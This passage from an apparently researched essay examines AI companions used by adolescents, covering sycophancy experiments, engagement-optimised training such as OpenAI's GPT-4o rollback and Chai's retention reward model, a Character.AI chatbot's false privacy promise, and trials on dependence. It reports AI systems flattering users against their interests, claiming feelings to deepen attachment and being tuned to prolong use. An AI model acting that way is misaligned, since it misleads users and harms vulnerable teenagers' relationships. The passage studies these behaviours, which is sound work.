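The live chat most closely resembles the girl's evening with her companion, and it produced the smallest effects. Participants still became about 25% more convinced that they were right, and about 10% less willing to apologize, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. In messages to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had received disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones.

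Tone made no significant difference to either conviction or repair. A warm reply that told people they were wrong had a similar effect to a cold one, which suggests that a companion can be kind without making its honesty less effective. Believing that an AI had written the reply didn't protect people from the reply's influence.

The experiments can't show whether the chatbot's agreement caused the harm. They compared an agreeing chatbot with one that disapproved of the user, so part of the difference may come from the disapproving chatbot making people more willing to apologize than they would have been on their own. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the experiments also had no group that decided without AI.

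Their own experiment included such a group. They gave 1,500 participants a selection of 30 decision tasks, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger, and recorded which way each person was leaning before some of them consulted a chatbot. Although the chatbot was sycophantic, users who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than participants who hadn't used one. Even a more sycophantic version didn't push people further apart than no chat. Users seem to have picked up useful information and allowed for the flattery. That weakens the claim that agreeable AI simply hardens people's views, but dividing money with a stranger is very different from facing a friend after an insult. In the girl's case, what matters most is what her friend is thinking, and no chatbot can supply that information.

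The human comparison has also drawn criticism. In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University argued that highly rated online comments and expert answers may not reflect real social life, where people are also likely to be sycophantic (quoted at length in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Cheng and colleagues replied that the right comparison depends on the role people expect AI to play. They had used judgments from outsiders with no stake in the conflict because many users treat AI as a neutral adviser, and their findings held when they used paid online workers instead. They called it an open question whether people close to the user would differ more or less from AI.

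That open question is the important one for a companion. A girl who tells another friend about the quarrel will often hear that she did nothing wrong, so a companion that agrees with her may be no worse than that confidant. But only the friend she insulted can show her that the joke hurt. Sycophancy therefore disrupts the first step in the argument most when it keeps the girl from going back to the friend she insulted.

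### Displacement and devaluation

The third step claims that teenagers talk to AI companions instead of people, and that people come to seem worse by comparison. Thao Ha, a psychologist at Arizona State University, and her co-authors, two of them high school students, discuss both claims in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health*. According to Arizona State University's *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows*, they call the first "relational displacement". They include the second in "maladaptive relational learning", in which teenagers start to expect their friends and partners to reply instantly and validate them constantly, as a chatbot does.

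The article draws on teenagers' accounts to make an argument. It doesn't measure what AI did to their social skills, despite the word "shows" in the university's headline. The accounts are still useful. Some teenagers described peers who went to a chatbot for validation after an argument with a partner, or who asked it for homework help when they might have asked a classmate. Ha is now recruiting 300 adolescents and their romantic partners for an 18-month study of how digital interactions affect relationships, which could provide some of the missing evidence.

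Existing figures give little support to the claim that companions displace time with friends, since most teenage companion users in the 2025 Common Sense Media survey still spent more time with friends than with companions. But the survey can't show how much time they would have spent with friends if companions didn't exist, and hours may be the wrong measure. The girl could sit with her friends at lunch every day and take only her difficult conversations to the companion. She would lose almost no time with people but much of her practice at handling friction. How much she loses depends on what she would have done without the companion. She misses out on practice if she would have called her friend, but the companion may have helped her if she would have lain awake drafting furious messages.

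Devaluation has some experimental support, again from adults. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study in which people who used a sycophantic AI became less satisfied with their social interactions than those who used a neutral one, though they spent no less time with others. *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related process called "norm leakage". People may carry habits from conversations with AI, which are instant, compliant and largely free of consequences, into conversations with humans. A boy used to giving a companion orders might become curt with his sister. This is a hypothesis, with some early evidence of short-term effects on social judgment.

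### Rehearsing with a machine

Some teenagers get little social practice for a companion to displace. Zohar and colleagues make an exception for people isolated by circumstances, such as a widow without family or someone confined to home by disability, and say that denying them companions would be cruel. They treat adolescents as the opposite case because adolescents still have to learn how to form relationships. But a 15-year-old too anxious to speak at lunch is both isolated and still learning. More friction is unlikely to help him if he already avoids all of it, and he may need an easier place to start.

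Defenders of social friction largely accept this. Neugnot-Cerioli writes that AI can help teenagers rehearse difficult conversations, especially those who struggle to reach trusted support. Ha and her co-authors see benefits for rural, disabled or LGBTQIA+ teenagers and for those with little access to counselling. The review *Conversational AI in Pediatric Mental Health* suggests that AI might help because a sense of anonymity and freedom from judgment seems to make disclosure easier, which may matter particularly to adolescents who worry about what their peers think.

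Researchers have built practice systems for young people, though these are not much like companions. *Immersive virtual reality psychotherapy for children and adolescents* describes a virtual classroom for 13- to 16-year-olds who are afraid of public speaking. A teenager gives a talk to 6 to 16 computer-generated listeners and earns up to five stars for speaking loudly and keeping eye contact. Four stars unlock the next level, and there are 15 variations, some with different audience reactions. In another programme, children aged 6 to 12 with ADHD practise in a virtual playground, train and supermarket, and receive immediate corrections. *Lilo* (2026) presents a system for practising digital communication and reviews earlier tools, including a program that held conversations with autistic teenagers while giving feedback on their non-verbal behaviour. It reports that early automated training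 meaningfully improved social communication, but that the systems had important limitations in how they interacted with users.

All of these systems have a defined task and give feedback on performance, and the virtual classroom gradually adds social friction by making the task harder as the teenager improves. A companion that soothes an anxious 15-year-old every evening doesn't become more demanding, so the success of structured training is weak evidence about whether he will ever speak at lunch.

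Practice with a machine also has to carry over to people, which is the hardest part to establish. A girl could rehearse an apology with her companion until the wording is perfect. But the companion can't refuse to forgive her or tell the rest of the class, and she can delete any reply she dislikes, so she would be practising without the fear that makes it difficult to apologise to a person.

Two studies show how uncertain the transfer is. In *Simulating the "cultural other"*, a ten-week comparison of two undergraduate classes learning English, students who practised with a voice-based AI did better in a later test of intercultural speaking than those who practised with classmates. The result is encouraging, but the participants were university students, and the researchers compared existing classes without assigning individuals at random. *Investigating a caregiver-assisted social skills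 group programme* reports a randomized trial of PEERS, a group course taught by people, for adolescents with brain injuries or cerebral palsy. The course raised participants' scores on a test of social knowledge by 6.8 points more than the control group's. The gain lasted for 26 weeks, and parents reported more invitations to get together, but the groups did not differ on the trial's main measure of social skills. If teenagers can learn the rules from a human instructor without a measurable gain in skill, learning them from a chatbot may not be enough either.

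Doubts about whether skills practiced with a companion carry over to friendships also pose a problem for the friction argument. Anyone who fears that comfortable habits will carry over has to explain why practiced skills wouldn't. One possible explanation is that apologizing takes skill, while giving up on a conversation doesn't. But if teenagers keep their expectations of software and of people entirely separate, neither an agreeable companion nor an argumentative one will teach them whether a joke is funny to their friends.

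### Disagreement for a reason

Even if the first three steps are true, it doesn't follow that companions should supply friction. If the problem is that companions displace people, a companion that argued, took offence and made up afterwards might make it worse, because it would be a better imitation of a friend. A limit on use would address displacement more directly. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that a companion shouldn't talk a teenager out of repairing a relationship with a person.

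A warning probably won't preserve social friction if a chatbot is sycophantic; its replies would have to change. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 adults discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot, and some saw a permanent warning banner. The strongest banner said that the AI might agree with users even when they were wrong, and that this had harmed people's relationships. It reduced trust slightly, but participants remained about as convinced that they were right and no more willing to make amends.

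It would be easy to change them badly. A designer who took the friction argument too literally might make a companion sulk, delay its answers or insult its user to toughen her up. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, offer a way to tell this from honest disagreement. They score a reply separately on whether its judgments follow the evidence and on whether it acknowledges the user's feelings accurately and respects her choices. Applied to the haircut quarrel, with invented replies, the two scores give four possibilities:

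| | Acknowledges her feelings | Ignores her feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the evidence | "It hurts when your best friend won't talk to you. I think the joke may have embarrassed her." | "You embarrassed her in public." |
| Takes her side without grounds | "You must feel awful. She's being oversensitive." | "She's being oversensitive." |

The top-left reply contains friction because the girl wanted to hear that she was right, but it also gives her a reason and something she could act on. The top-right reply is equally accurate but cold, which Pulipaka and colleagues call the "paternalism trap".

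Two of their rules help distinguish a reasoned objection from a contrary one. A model should hold its position when a user merely insists, and revise it when the user provides relevant new facts. If the girl writes "just take my side", the companion's assessment should stay the same. If she explains that she and her friend had swapped haircut jokes all week and that her friend started it, the assessment should soften. A companion built to be difficult would object either way, so its reactions couldn't teach her which jokes hurt people.

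Current models have difficulty disagreeing with users while staying warm. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight widely used models on 500 scenarios in which a simulated user applied pressure over five messages. The models tended either to give in or, when instructed to put accuracy first, to respond coldly. The simulated users weren't designed to represent minors, so a test for companions used by minors would need scenarios closer to adolescents' lives.

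Users might not resent a less flattering reply. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants rated replies that ranged from critical to extremely flattering. Ratings of warmth generally peaked at a middle level that combined support with balanced analysis, and excessive validation made the AI seem biased and less reliable. The scenarios included conflicts at work, so the results are a better guide to adults than to teenagers. In conflicts within personal relationships, however, perceived warmth rose again at the most flattering level, so flattery may feel most like kindness to users such as a girl who has just fallen out with her best friend.

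## What makes a companion comfortable, and for whom

Comfort is the ease a user feels with a companion that doesn't judge them. Flattery is only one reason a teenager might feel it. Comfort has at least six sources: warmth, agreement, claims of feeling and commitment, memory, constant availability, and privacy from other people. Companion apps usually supply all six at once, so a regulator who wants to restrict one needs to know whether removing it would spoil the rest.

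### Separating the sources of comfort

Suppose a 13-year-old boy writes to his companion at 11:40 on a Thursday night: "Didn't make the team. Coach hates me. I'm quitting." Here are five invented replies.

| What the reply offers | Reply |
|---|---|
| Warmth without agreement | "Oh no, that's a horrible thing to find out. It doesn't have to mean he hates you, though. Did he give a reason?" |
| Agreement without warmth | "He is probably biased against you. Quitting makes sense." |
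| Claimed feelings and commitment | "My heart broke when I read that. I'll never leave you out." |
| Memory | "In March you told me he'd praised your passing. Has something changed?" |
| Help without a claim to care | "Missing out hurts, and tonight is a bad time to decide about quitting. You could ask him tomorrow what to work on." |

*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of 58 sources by Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), lists "affective mirroring and validation" as a single design feature of companions. The first two replies separate sympathy from agreement, as the replies about the haircut joke did. The last reply is useful and reasonably kind without implying that software has feelings.

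The reply about a broken heart takes no position on the coach and gives no advice. It comforts the boy only if he responds to it as though somebody cared. The psychiatrist Nina Vasan gives stronger examples of such language in Sanford (2025), *Why AI companions and young people can make for a dangerous mix*, including "I dream about you". She adds that young people know companions are fantasy, but the companions still feel like friends to them.

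A companion that claims to have feelings can also make a user uncomfortable. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classed as probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds. One user said a character acted upset when told the user would be away. Another knew the chatbot wasn't real but still felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot. Nobody verified the writers' ages, and the researchers selected posts using terms associated with attachment and overuse, so the posts show what these relationships can be like but not how common such experiences are.

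Memory makes a companion feel like someone who knows the user. In *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots*, a diary study that did not focus on minors, references to past conversations helped people build a relationship with a chatbot. Memory can also help a companion disagree with the user, as when it reminds the boy that his coach once praised him. But OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that memory had sometimes worsened sycophancy, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

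The other two sources of comfort don't depend on what the reply says. At 11:40 the boy's friends are asleep, but the companion answers within seconds. Namvarpour and colleagues found that 1,553 of the posts touched on constant availability, anonymity or freedom from judgment. One user valued getting support without waiting for permission or an appointment. Another tried different pronouns in a chat because it felt less awkward than trying them with a person.

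A teenager may confide in a companion because no classmate will find out, but has no assurance that the company running it will keep the conversation private. When consumer groups tested a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist, it replied, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me" (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*). The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. By late November, the chats of 2.1 million minors were up for auction (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*). Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of user data (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). On 2 December, the company announced a buyer that would pay more than $32 million for its consumer platform and AI models (*Character.ai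 Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026).

### Relational and transparent replies

The most direct evidence about what young adolescents like comes from *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025). They recruited 284 American parent-child pairs for a preregistered online experiment. The children were 11 to 15 years old (average 13), and 58% had used a companion app.

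Each participant read, in random order, two conversations between a chatbot and a student whose group had ignored their ideas for a school project. The researchers generated both with GPT-4.5 and matched their lengths (175 and 179 words). One chatbot used a relational style, which means claiming feelings, closeness or commitment: "But I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." The other used a transparent style, which means being supportive but stating that the system is an AI without feelings: "While AI doesn't experience feelings, it knows being ignored can be upsetting". Both encouraged the student to talk to the group.

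Among the adolescents who preferred one style or liked both equally, 66.8% chose the relational style, 13.8% chose the transparent style and 19.4% liked both equally. Of the parents, who chose for their children, 53.4% chose the relational style and 28.8% the transparent one. Parents were more cautious than their children, but most didn't object to a chatbot that claimed to care.

These percentages leave out 27 adolescents and 16 parents who wanted neither chatbot, along with a few who weren't sure. Including them lowers the relational style's share to about 60% of adolescents and half of parents. A company that compared only the two styles would overlook the adolescents who wanted neither, a group nearly as large as the 35 or so who preferred the transparent style.

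The adolescents also rated each chatbot on scales from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Relational | Transparent | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 | Yes |
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 | Yes |
| Likability | 4.38 | 3.77 | Yes |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 | Yes |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 | No |

Kim and colleagues conclude that relational language mainly changes how adolescents feel about a chatbot, not necessarily how useful they think it is. The closeness ratings support the claim about feelings. The claim about usefulness is less secure. The gap in helpfulness (0.41 points) was wider than the gap in trust (0.31), and although it narrowly missed significance in their model, that doesn't show that the two chatbots seemed equally helpful.

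The experiment does not isolate the effect of claiming to care, either. The relational chatbot was also more affirming, telling the student "Your ideas matter so much", while the transparent one suggested that groups sometimes overlook good ideas unintentionally. The transparent chatbot referred to AI as "it", which sounds stilted. The student thanked the chatbot only in the relational conversation. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that differences in perceived warmth may have contributed to the results.

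An adolescent who chose the relational chatbot may therefore have wanted its warmth or praise and been indifferent to whether it claimed to care. To find out, researchers would need to add a chatbot that was just as warm but made no such claim, as in the first reply to the boy who missed the team. The comparison would show how much comfort young users would lose under a rule against chatbots claiming to have feelings.

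The participants also only read strangers' conversations, and judged each within a few minutes. Someone who confides in a companion every night for months might find its promises more persuasive over time, or repetitive. Kim and colleagues did not measure dependence, so their results show how appealing a style is but not how it affects users.

### Who was drawn to the relational style

Kim and colleagues also compared the adolescents' relationships and moods, mostly on scales where the average in a reference population is 50 and the standard deviation is 10. Parents of adolescents who preferred the relational style rated their children's family relationships at 46.6 on average, compared with 51.9 for parents of those who preferred the transparent style. Adolescents who preferred the relational style also reported more stress (55.8 compared with 51.6) and more anxiety (51.3 compared with 44.9).

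Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot scored about four points lower on peer relationships than those who liked both chatbots equally, but did not differ significantly from those who preferred the transparent one. Parent-reported depressive symptoms were not significantly linked to preference. Differences in social isolation were in the same direction as those in anxiety, but no two groups differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

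The paper's subtitle refers to adolescents "who are socially and emotionally vulnerable", which may suggest a more troubled group than the scores indicate. Adolescents who preferred the relational style had roughly average anxiety, and their family relationships were about a third of a standard deviation below average. It would be just as accurate to emphasize the 35 or so who preferred the transparent style. They had the most unusual anxiety score and were calmer than most people their age.

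The links are also correlational. Anxiety might make a child want reassurance, or relational chatbots might already have made some of the children more anxious. A third factor, such as how their parents treat technology, might affect both. Kim and colleagues cite research in which anxiety and depression at age 13 predicted a stronger motivation later on to use technology for company and escape. That fits the first explanation, but it can't show which came first for the children in their own sample.

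### Social compensation

Social compensation, the idea that people turn to technology for contact they lack offline, is one explanation for why troubled adolescents might prefer a companion that claims to care. Psychologists applied the idea to social media before AI companions existed. If it's right, a companion's comfort matters most to users who get the least comfort elsewhere. The boy who didn't make the team may hardly need the companion's sympathy if his older sister is still awake to talk, but he may need it badly if nobody at home asks about his day.

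The evidence for compensation is mixed. Kim and colleagues cite a study of Danish high-school students in which those who had socially supportive conversations with chatbots reported more loneliness and less social support than non-users. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), which Kim and colleagues describe as a study of adults, found that companion users with smaller social networks didn't use chatbots more intensively but did disclose slightly more about themselves. Compensation may therefore affect what people tell a companion more than how often they talk to it. If so, a limit on hours would be a poor way to target the users who rely on it most.

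How much a person wants company may also affect how human the software seems. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), which was not designed to study minors, assigned 183 people to use a companion chatbot or play word games for 21 days. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), those who wanted social connection attributed more human qualities to the chatbot, and people who did so reported larger effects on their interactions with others. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness. Children may therefore differ in whether they take a chatbot's claim of affection as sincere or dismiss it as a gimmick.

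When a companion compensates for support a child lacks, the comfort can either help him find that support or make him less likely to look for it. Suppose the boy has nobody else to tell. The companion might calm him down enough to sleep, and he might ask the coach for advice the next day. Or he might feel so much better that he never mentions the team to anyone. He might rate the conversation equally highly in both cases.

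Young people report both outcomes. One user in the Reddit posts said that practising romantic conversations had given them the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. Another said that the chatbot gave them so much of what they wanted that real people found it harder to meet their expectations. The parents in Kim and colleagues' experiment seem to have had the helpful outcome in mind, since they favoured the relational style especially when they imagined a child who was lonely, socially anxious or judged by peers. But those children would also have the fewest people to notice if the companion began to replace their relationships with people.

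A safety standard would do better to treat each source of comfort separately, because it can't solve this problem by classing all comfort as harmful for vulnerable children and harmless for the rest. Removing all comfort might leave the loneliest users with nothing, while keeping every source of it would give them the strongest reasons to stay with the companion. A standard could let the companion still reply to the boy late at night and sympathize with him, but forbid it to promise that it will never leave him.

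### How training favours comfort

A company can unintentionally build a product that appeals strongly to lonely children. Developers often refine a language model through reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rates the model's replies and training makes highly rated replies more likely. If the score depends partly on users' immediate reactions, it reflects the boy's approval at 11:40 p.m. but not his opinion a month later, when he might wish somebody had talked him out of quitting.

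In April 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's GPT-4o model using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal. OpenAI later wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the model's shift towards sycophancy. It believed that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

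The failure got through testing for a similar reason. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI launched it. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice that users come to regret, but a user attached to a companion might report high satisfaction for years.

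Chai Research, which runs an app of characters and virtual friends, described a more direct method in Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. The researchers trained a second model to predict whether a reply would keep a conversation going. In the simplest version, each past reply received a label:

y = 1 if the user wrote back, and y = 0 if the user did not

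When someone sent a new message, the chatbot generated several candidate replies, and the app displayed the one with the highest predicted chance of getting an answer (y = 1). Suppose the boy is 80% likely to answer the reply "My heart broke when I read that" and 50% likely to answer one advising him to speak to the coach tomorrow. The app would send the first reply. If he had received the advice, felt better and gone to sleep without answering, the advice would have been labelled 0, the same as if he had left in disgust.

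The numbers in that example are invented, but Irvine and colleagues found that the method lengthened Chai users' conversations by up to 70% and raised retention, the share of users who return after a given number of days, by more than 30%. The language model they used is now very old, but their result still shows that a company can train for continued conversation without asking whether the conversation did the user any good.

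Training a companion for engagement favours whatever keeps people typing, which could be an argument or a cliffhanger as well as comfort. In *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues (2026) analysed what 3,363 Americans under 18 typed into AI apps on devices with parental monitoring software. They classified each day's use of an app by theme. Friend-like conversation appeared on 6% of the days, compared with 62% for use as a tool. Young users typed the most words on days involving violence, followed by sexual role-play, romantic role-play and emotional support. The researchers didn't study how companies trained the apps, so it is an inference that engagement training would push products for minors towards those themes.

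### What companies gain from comfort

Company documents show that some developers have measured success by continued use. Irvine and colleagues call retention the overall metric that companies "will often aim to optimise". Li and colleagues report that Microsoft measured long-term engagement with its companion XiaoIce by the number of conversational turns per session. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said that it did not measure success by time spent or clicks, but that it did pay attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly. It also said that it expected people whom ChatGPT helped to be more willing to subscribe.

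Sanford quotes Vasan, who attributes companions' agreeableness to a "profit motive" to bring users back. This is a reasonable inference by an expert, not something a company has documented. Adults in experiments by Cheng and colleagues were more inclined to return to a sycophantic chatbot, and a company that sells advertising or charges by the message earns more when people stay longer.

A company's incentive to prolong conversations depends on how it charges. Under a flat monthly subscription, each extra message uses computing power and brings in no revenue, so the company benefits if a child renews but not if the child chats late into the night. It would still have reason to encourage attachment, since a user who believes a companion would miss them may hesitate to cancel. A rule against advertising to minors would therefore remove one incentive to prolong conversations but leave the incentive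 to encourage attachment.

Popularity does not guarantee revenue either. Character.AI had a devoted teenage following, but it went bankrupt after lawsuits over the deaths of minors and what Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, calls "significant revenue struggles". Yet in March 2023, when it had no revenue, investors had valued it at more than a billion dollars. They were probably paying partly for the size and loyalty of its audience. If so, a young company can profit from users' attachment long before those users pay.

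## Dependence and whether comfortable conversation causes it

A company can profit from its users whether they enjoy the product or can't cope without it, but for a child the difference matters a great deal. Many critics of AI companions think that comfort turns enjoyment into need. If a companion is always warm, agreeable and available, a child may use it to get through every bad evening and gradually lose any other way of coping. Researchers have tested parts of this argument in several trials, but the participants were adults and most of the trials measured something milder than dependence.

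### Five users and an outage

Emotional dependence means relying on a companion to manage feelings, with loss of control or damage to other parts of life. A person can also keep coming back for other reasons, and the behavior looks much the same from the outside. Suppose five 15-year-olds each use a companion app for 90 minutes a day, and then the app stops working for a week.

| User | What happens during the outage | What it suggests |
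|---|---|---|
| A boy who writes pirate stories with a character | He is bored for an evening, then picks up his guitar | Frequent use |
| A girl who has confided in the same companion for a year | She misses it and tells a friend so, but sleeps and goes to school as usual | Attachment |
| A boy who has the companion plan his essays | He hands in his history essay late and is otherwise fine | Practical reliance |
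| A girl who opens the app whenever she panics | She can't calm down any other way and stays home from school | Emotional dependence |
| A boy who has deleted the app four times and reinstalled it each time | He is restless and spends half the night hunting for a substitute | Possible addiction |

The outage shows differences between the five users that counting their minutes on the app would miss. It shows what each had been getting from the app and whether they could manage without it.

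The girl who has confided in her companion for a year is the easiest to misjudge. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* lists four signs of attachment: wanting to stay close, distress at separation, turning to the other for comfort, and feeling secure enough in the relationship to go off and do other things. The girl shows at least two of these signs, and neither means that anything is wrong. The fourth is a benefit, although the paper acknowledges that it has the weakest evidence. The paper argues that society should try to prevent only harmful attachments to companions.

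Addiction is the hardest of the five to establish. Psychiatry has no official diagnosis of addiction to a chatbot. The nearest recognized condition is gaming disorder, which is listed in the International Classification of Diseases (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*). Researchers borrow its signs, such as constant preoccupation, a need for increasing use, distress on stopping, and failed attempts to cut down. A teenager can be both addicted and emotionally dependent, but the boy who keeps reinstalling the app may just want to find out what happens next in a story that gives him no comfort.

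### What the questionnaires measure

Researchers can rarely observe an outage, so they use questionnaires, many of which don't distinguish between the five users. In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and compared each study's definition of the problem with its questions. Six studies defined the problem as psychological or emotional dependence, but only one of them used questions that mainly measured dependence, and four used questions about compulsive behaviour. Researchers had adapted many of the scales from older ones about social media, smartphones or computers, and one study took seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction.

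One scale in the review included the statements "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information", "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT" and "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend". Suppose users rate each from 1 to 5 and the researcher adds up the answers. A boy who uses ChatGPT only for homework might answer 5, 3 and 1. A lonely girl who never asks it for facts might answer 1, 3 and 5. Both score 9, so the researcher can't tell from the total which of them needs help.

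*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) also identifies the opposite problem. Some scales measure closeness but not harm, so they count attachment as dependence. The review mentions a survey of 1,000 chatbot users in which 76% showed light to moderate dependence. That figure probably includes many people who would hardly notice if their chatbot were unavailable for a week.

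The word "dependence" in a title is a poor guide to a study's subject. *Pathways linking AI dependence to psychological distress* uses it to mean excessive reliance on AI in thinking and academic work. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* used a scale that covered insecurity without AI and worry about being replaced by it, which, according to the paper, may not be addiction in the clinical sense. A regulator would learn little from either result about a 14-year-old who can't sleep without saying goodnight to a companion.

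### A month with a warmer or colder AI

To show that comfort causes dependence, an experiment would have to vary only how comforting a companion is and follow its users until some could no longer stop using it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It reports two trials, with a total of 3,534 British adults, that controlled how strongly an AI tried to form a relationship with each participant.

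Telling a chatbot to be friendly is an imprecise way to do this, since users can talk it into behaving differently. Kirk and colleagues instead altered the language model's internal state, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. They trained a steering vector, a further list of numbers that represents the direction from formal, distant replies towards relationship-seeking ones, and added some multiple of it:

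new state = old state + λ × steering vector

When λ (lambda) is 0, the model behaves as usual. At +1 it jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had experiences and shows a personal interest in the user. At −1 it is cold and formal. The relationship-seeking versions therefore combined a relational style with humour and a stronger personality. The researchers used five settings between −1 and +1 on Llama-3.1-70B, an old model that was small even at the time. A separate test with 297 people confirmed that the settings changed the model's manner in even steps without making it less coherent.

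In the main trial, 2,028 people talked to one of the five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later. The trial also randomized whether people discussed emotional matters or British politics, and whether the model remembered earlier chats.

Kirk and colleagues set out to separate liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes she stopped enjoying years ago. Wanting a warm AI more while liking it less could be an early sign of dependence.

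After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per conversation, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the change came from people growing to like the relationship-avoiding versions. People never rated the relationship-seeking versions as significantly more helpful.

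Participants' desire for the AI's company rose, however. To measure separation distress, Kirk and colleagues asked participants each week how sad they felt when conversations ended. This sadness was about 6 points higher with relationship-seeking AI. It also rose by roughly 2 points a week in every group over the month, and somewhat faster with the warmer versions. People who had used those versions were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, again by about 6 points, even as their sense that the AI understood them was falling.

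The rise in sadness is less alarming for two reasons. Most of it came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access, and the end of any pleasant routine can be a little sad. It also happened with the cold versions, so talking to the same AI every day seems to create some attachment however the AI behaves. At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. On average, those with warm versions were not significantly more likely to do so than those with cold ones.

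About 23% of individual participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Relationship-seeking AI produced this pattern in about 4 more people per 100 than relationship-avoiding AI did. When people also discussed emotional matters, the figure was about 9 per 100. Kirk and colleagues call the pattern a signal of dependency formation, which is a reasonable name for a warning sign. But it describes only the direction in which someone's ratings moved, and doesn't show that anyone lost sleep, neglected friends or tried to stop and failed.

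Conversations with the warm version lifted people's mood slightly, but this effect faded over the weeks. After a month, people who used the warm and cold versions had similar levels of depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connection, so relationship-seeking had neither measurably helped nor harmed their mental health. Those assigned to emotional topics had marginally worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics.

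### Why moderate warmth had the strongest effect

Appeal, attachment, the sense that the AI was a friend and the wish for future companionship all peaked at the moderate warmth setting (λ = 0.5) and were lower at λ = +1. Kirk and colleagues compare this with the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at a robot that looks almost human. A user may enjoy an AI that remembers to ask about her day but be put off by one that describes its own childhood.

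This gives adults some protection against the crudest attempts to win their affection, but not against a companion that seeks a relationship just enough to make them most attached. A company that tests its product on users has every reason to find that level. A reviewer who checked companions only for gushing declarations of love would therefore pass the versions to which people became most attached. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 was equivalent to a λ of about 0.28, and that models had been getting more relationship-seeking since 2023.

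We don't know whether adolescents would also recoil from the strongest setting. A 13-year-old with less experience of insincere adults might find it thrilling. In the experiment by Kim, Xie and Yang, most 11- to 15-year-olds preferred a chatbot that said it cared, but its claims were fairly mild and nobody has rated them on the same scale.

### Three weeks of agreement

Agreement is a different source of comfort, and that comfort may wear off more slowly. Ibrahim and colleagues studied agreement in five experiments with 3,075 people. Cheng and colleagues had compared an agreeing chatbot with a disapproving one. Ibrahim and colleagues mainly compared an agreeing chatbot with a neutral one, and they gave all versions the same instructions about tone so that any difference would come from the active agreement.

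In the first experiment, 228 people said they cared much more about receiving understanding and validation from someone close to them than from an AI. Yet when another 391 people discussed a problem with an AI, those who used a sycophantic version felt more understood and validated than those who used a neutral one. In the third experiment, 592 people had one such conversation and then imagined discussing the same problem with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic AI expected that being understood would take more effort, and they were more inclined to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough. Both effects were small. A girl who talks to her AI companion about a quarrel with her best friend might feel the same way and never mention it to her sister.

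The three-week experiment assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to none. Those with an AI discussed a personal matter with it every other day. By the end, people with the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to take a problem to the AI as to close friends and family. They also felt almost as well understood by the AI as by people. The gap was 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.56 for the neutral version. This narrow gap statistically explained part of their modestly lower satisfaction with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70).

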